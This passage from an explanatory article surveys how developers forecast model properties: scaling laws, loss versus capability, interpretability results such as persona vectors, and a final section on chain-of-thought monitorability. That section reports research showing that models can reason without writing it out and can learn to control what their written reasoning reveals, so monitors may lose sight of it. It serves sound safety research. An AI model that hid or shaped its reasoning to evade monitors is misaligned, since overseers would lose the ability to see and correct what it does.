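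Nothing in the formula was adjusted to fit these curves, so the result is much stronger than another good fit. But the formula is not fully independent of training. Counting word sequences can't give $\gamma$ for long contexts, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of well-trained models. Several architectures gave consistent values, which is good evidence that $\gamma$ is a property of the text.

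The researchers also assume that a network quickly learns to use everything within its reach, which they expect to be false for shallow networks. Their models had a useful reach of only a few dozen tokens, whereas current models accept more than 100,000. The formula gives only the exponent for data, so a developer would still have to measure the other constants.

Power-law scaling may arise in more than one way. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) found it in models trained on random walks through graphs, where the data have no explicit power-law structure. Cagnetta and colleagues acknowledge this result.

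### From loss to capability

Users care more about what a model can do than about its loss. Suppose a task requires ten tokens in a row to be right, and a model gets each one right with probability $p$. Its success rate is $p^{10}$, which is 11% at $p = 0.8$, 35% at 0.9 and 60% at 0.95. A steady improvement on single tokens can therefore look like a sudden new ability. The average loss also mixes many skills. Biderman and colleagues cite Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), who found abrupt gains in particular skills beneath a smooth overall curve, but could see them only after splitting the loss by type of example.

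Developers have nevertheless forecast some benchmark scores. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Meta's Llama 3 team forecast how much probability its largest model would assign to the correct answers in a science exam, then used results from other models to convert that into a score. The predicted score was slightly too low. Both developers made these predictions before or during a large training run, but each needed a benchmark on which smaller models already made measurable progress. GPT-4 also reversed the trend on one test where larger models had been doing worse.

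Later stages of training widen the gap. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers use *reinforcement learning* (RL), which rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits to *perplexity*, the exponential of the loss. (A loss of 1.94 is a perplexity of $e^{1.94} \approx 7$, about as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.) Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but that it does not measure what RL adds.

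That omission is large. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, GPT-4o and o3 had losses of about 0.904 and 0.902 but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal losses scored 130, 133 and 140. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits RL with much of o3's gain over GPT-4o, though he also notes that loss has tracked progress remarkably well while many benchmarks became obsolete.

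Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much of the progress in open-weight models does not show up in their loss. Among reasoning models with the same base perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' unreleased models.

Loss is also easier to manipulate than it looks. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that someone could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly. Manipulation matters more to a regulator than to a developer who wants an accurate forecast, but the example shows the same gap between predicting text and being able to do things.

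### Interpretability's record before training

Interpretability has fewer successes, and in most of them it is hard to tell how much the internal analysis contributed. Olsson and colleagues' smeared-key experiment is still the clearest case of researchers using a circuit to make a prediction about a changed architecture.

Induction heads also influenced the search for alternatives to attention that need less computation. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues found that existing *state-space models*, a kind of fixed-memory architecture, did poorly on two small artificial tasks: the pattern completion that induction heads perform, and looking up a value that had appeared with a given key. They designed a layer that could store earlier tokens and compare them with later ones, and a model built with it nearly matched a transformer on ordinary text.

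A year later, in *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that 82% of the remaining gap in perplexity between attention and a related family of architectures came from tokens that require this kind of recall. Designers could see from this what to fix, but Arora and colleagues reached the finding by sorting the models' errors, without looking at circuits. Researchers had also used key-and-value tasks well before anyone described induction heads. So although the circuit work made recall an obvious thing to test, it probably wasn't necessary.

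*Attention sinks* are a similar case. Xiao, Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that many attention heads put a large share of their attention on the first token of a text, whatever that token is. A head's attention must add up to 100%, so it has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. The researchers pretrained small models with a dedicated token to receive this attention, which made the models more stable on very long texts.

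In 2025 Qiu, Wang and colleagues, working on Alibaba's Qwen models, added a gate that lets each head reduce its own output:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW)$$

Here $Y$ is the attention head's output, $X$ is its input, $W$ is a learned matrix, and $\sigma$ keeps every entry of the gate between 0 and 1. The gate improved performance in models with up to 15 billion weights, and the average share of attention on the first token fell from nearly half to about 5%. Qiu and colleagues found the best gate by training about 30 variants and comparing them. Internal analysis helped them explain why it worked, but a developer who had only compared scores would have picked the same one.

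*Persona Vectors* comes closer to a prediction that depends on internal analysis. In a project led from Anthropic, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice, flattery and making up facts. As in steering, they used contrasting prompts, some asking the model to show a trait and others asking it to avoid the trait. This gave a direction $v$, which they scaled to length 1.

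To predict what a set of training answers would do, they compared each answer $y$ with the answer $y'$ that the model would have given anyway:

$$\Delta P = \text{average of } \big(h(x, y) - h(x, y')\big) \cdot v$$

Here $h(x, y)$ is the model's average activation over answer $y$ to question $x$. If the training answers average 3 along the flattery direction and the model's own answers average 1, the difference is 2, and fine-tuning should make the model more prone to flattery. In two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights, this difference predicted quite well how strongly a trait would appear after fine-tuning. Using it also revealed harmful examples among real conversations, which a language model that screened the text had missed.

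Adding the unwanted direction to the activations during fine-tuning also changed the result of training. Fine-tuning then shifted the weights less in that direction, and the finished model showed less of the trait. This harmed the model's general abilities less than subtracting the direction after training.

For whole datasets, the analysis mostly saved effort, because a developer could instead fine-tune a small model on the data and test it. For the examples that screening missed, it gave information that reading the text had not. The method needs a trained model and a trait that someone has already thought to name, and it forecasts only the effect of fine-tuning, not of a new architecture or pretraining corpus.

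Sometimes design helps interpretability instead. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata, returns to InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata finds that 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret when the model is given later architectural improvements, with no change in its size or training data. Engineers made those improvements to help deep layers learn, not to make neurons readable, but designers could now aim for readable neurons too. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, calls the broader argument a working hypothesis.

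### Predicting whether a model can be overseen

Safety researchers most want to predict whether they can catch a new model misbehaving. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and a person or another AI system can act as a monitor by reading it for signs of misbehavior. *Monitorability* is how well the monitor can predict what the model does.

In December 2025 OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported a controlled experiment on how model size affects monitorability. Researchers trained a family of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and gave each the same kind of RL. They expected larger models to do more of their thinking internally. At similar levels of ability, a smaller model that reasoned longer was often easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. The researchers trained each model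 only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. They also followed two large RL runs and found little change in monitorability, but warned that much longer runs might reduce it.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, continued this work at OpenAI with two indirect measures. One is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, since a monitor can't read reasoning that isn't written down. The other is how well the model can control what its written reasoning shows. They found that lower base-model perplexity and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning, while RL and training on text generated by other models could increase control over written reasoning. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up, though they call both measures imperfect.

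Loss is therefore still useful despite Kaplan's objection, because a developer who can forecast a lower loss for a new base model can also expect its unwritten reasoning to improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that the two are strongly correlated and asks every leading company to publish its own figures. However, the forecast covers only the direction of change, and it would fail for an architecture that reasons better internally at the same loss.

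The UK AI Security Institute has already tested a forecast of this kind. In May 2026 it described how oversight of AI systems was likely to erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties oversight depends on were weakening, as the institute had forecast, and "some faster than we anticipated".

Developers may be able to train some monitorability back in. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning $C$ carries information about its output $Y$. The quantity is *mutual information*:

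$$I(C; Y) = \text{average of } \log_2 \frac{P(Y \mid C)}{P(Y)}$$

If an output has a 25% chance before someone reads the reasoning and is certain afterward, the reasoning supplied 2 bits. The researchers chose the property they wanted first and then built a procedure to produce it, which is close to what Biderman and colleagues mean by designing training. They tested the procedure on three models whose reasoning had become less informative through other training, and monitorability improved in all three. This took a definition and an experiment, but no knowledge of circuits. The procedure is still a repair applied late in training.

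Good behaviour has proved harder to design. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to give a model good values and conduct, "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer can therefore train a model to have a trait and see that trait in tests that resemble the training, but still not know how the model will behave elsewhere.

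Lindsey, who also worked on persona vectors, wants interpretability to help anticipate how training will shape alignment. But his team has moved away from the goal of fully understanding networks, and now spends much of its effort catching misbehaviour as it happens and tracing the causes afterwards. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Tracing a cause could lead to a better training recipe, and the test would be whether the new recipe prevents the behaviour in situations that neither the training nor the investigation covered.

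The table lists the main predictions, including the earlier ones about learning rates and Canon layers.

| Approach | Property predicted | When | Largest scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling law | Final pretraining loss | Before the large run, from smaller ones | 70 billion weights for Chinchilla |
| Theory based on text statistics | How fast loss falls with more data | After measuring the text, partly with trained models | Small transformers |
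| Theory of wide networks (μP) | Best learning rate | Before the large run, after tuning a small model | 6.7 billion weights |
| Controlled experiments (Canon layers) | Which architectures do better | Before the large runs | 8 billion weights |
| Circuit analysis (smeared keys) | Whether and how early in-context learning appears | Before training | Small transformers |
| Persona vectors | Shift in a named trait | Before fine-tuning an existing model | 8 billion weights |
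| Base-model perplexity | Direction of change in unwritten reasoning | Once the loss is known or forecast | OpenAI's own models |
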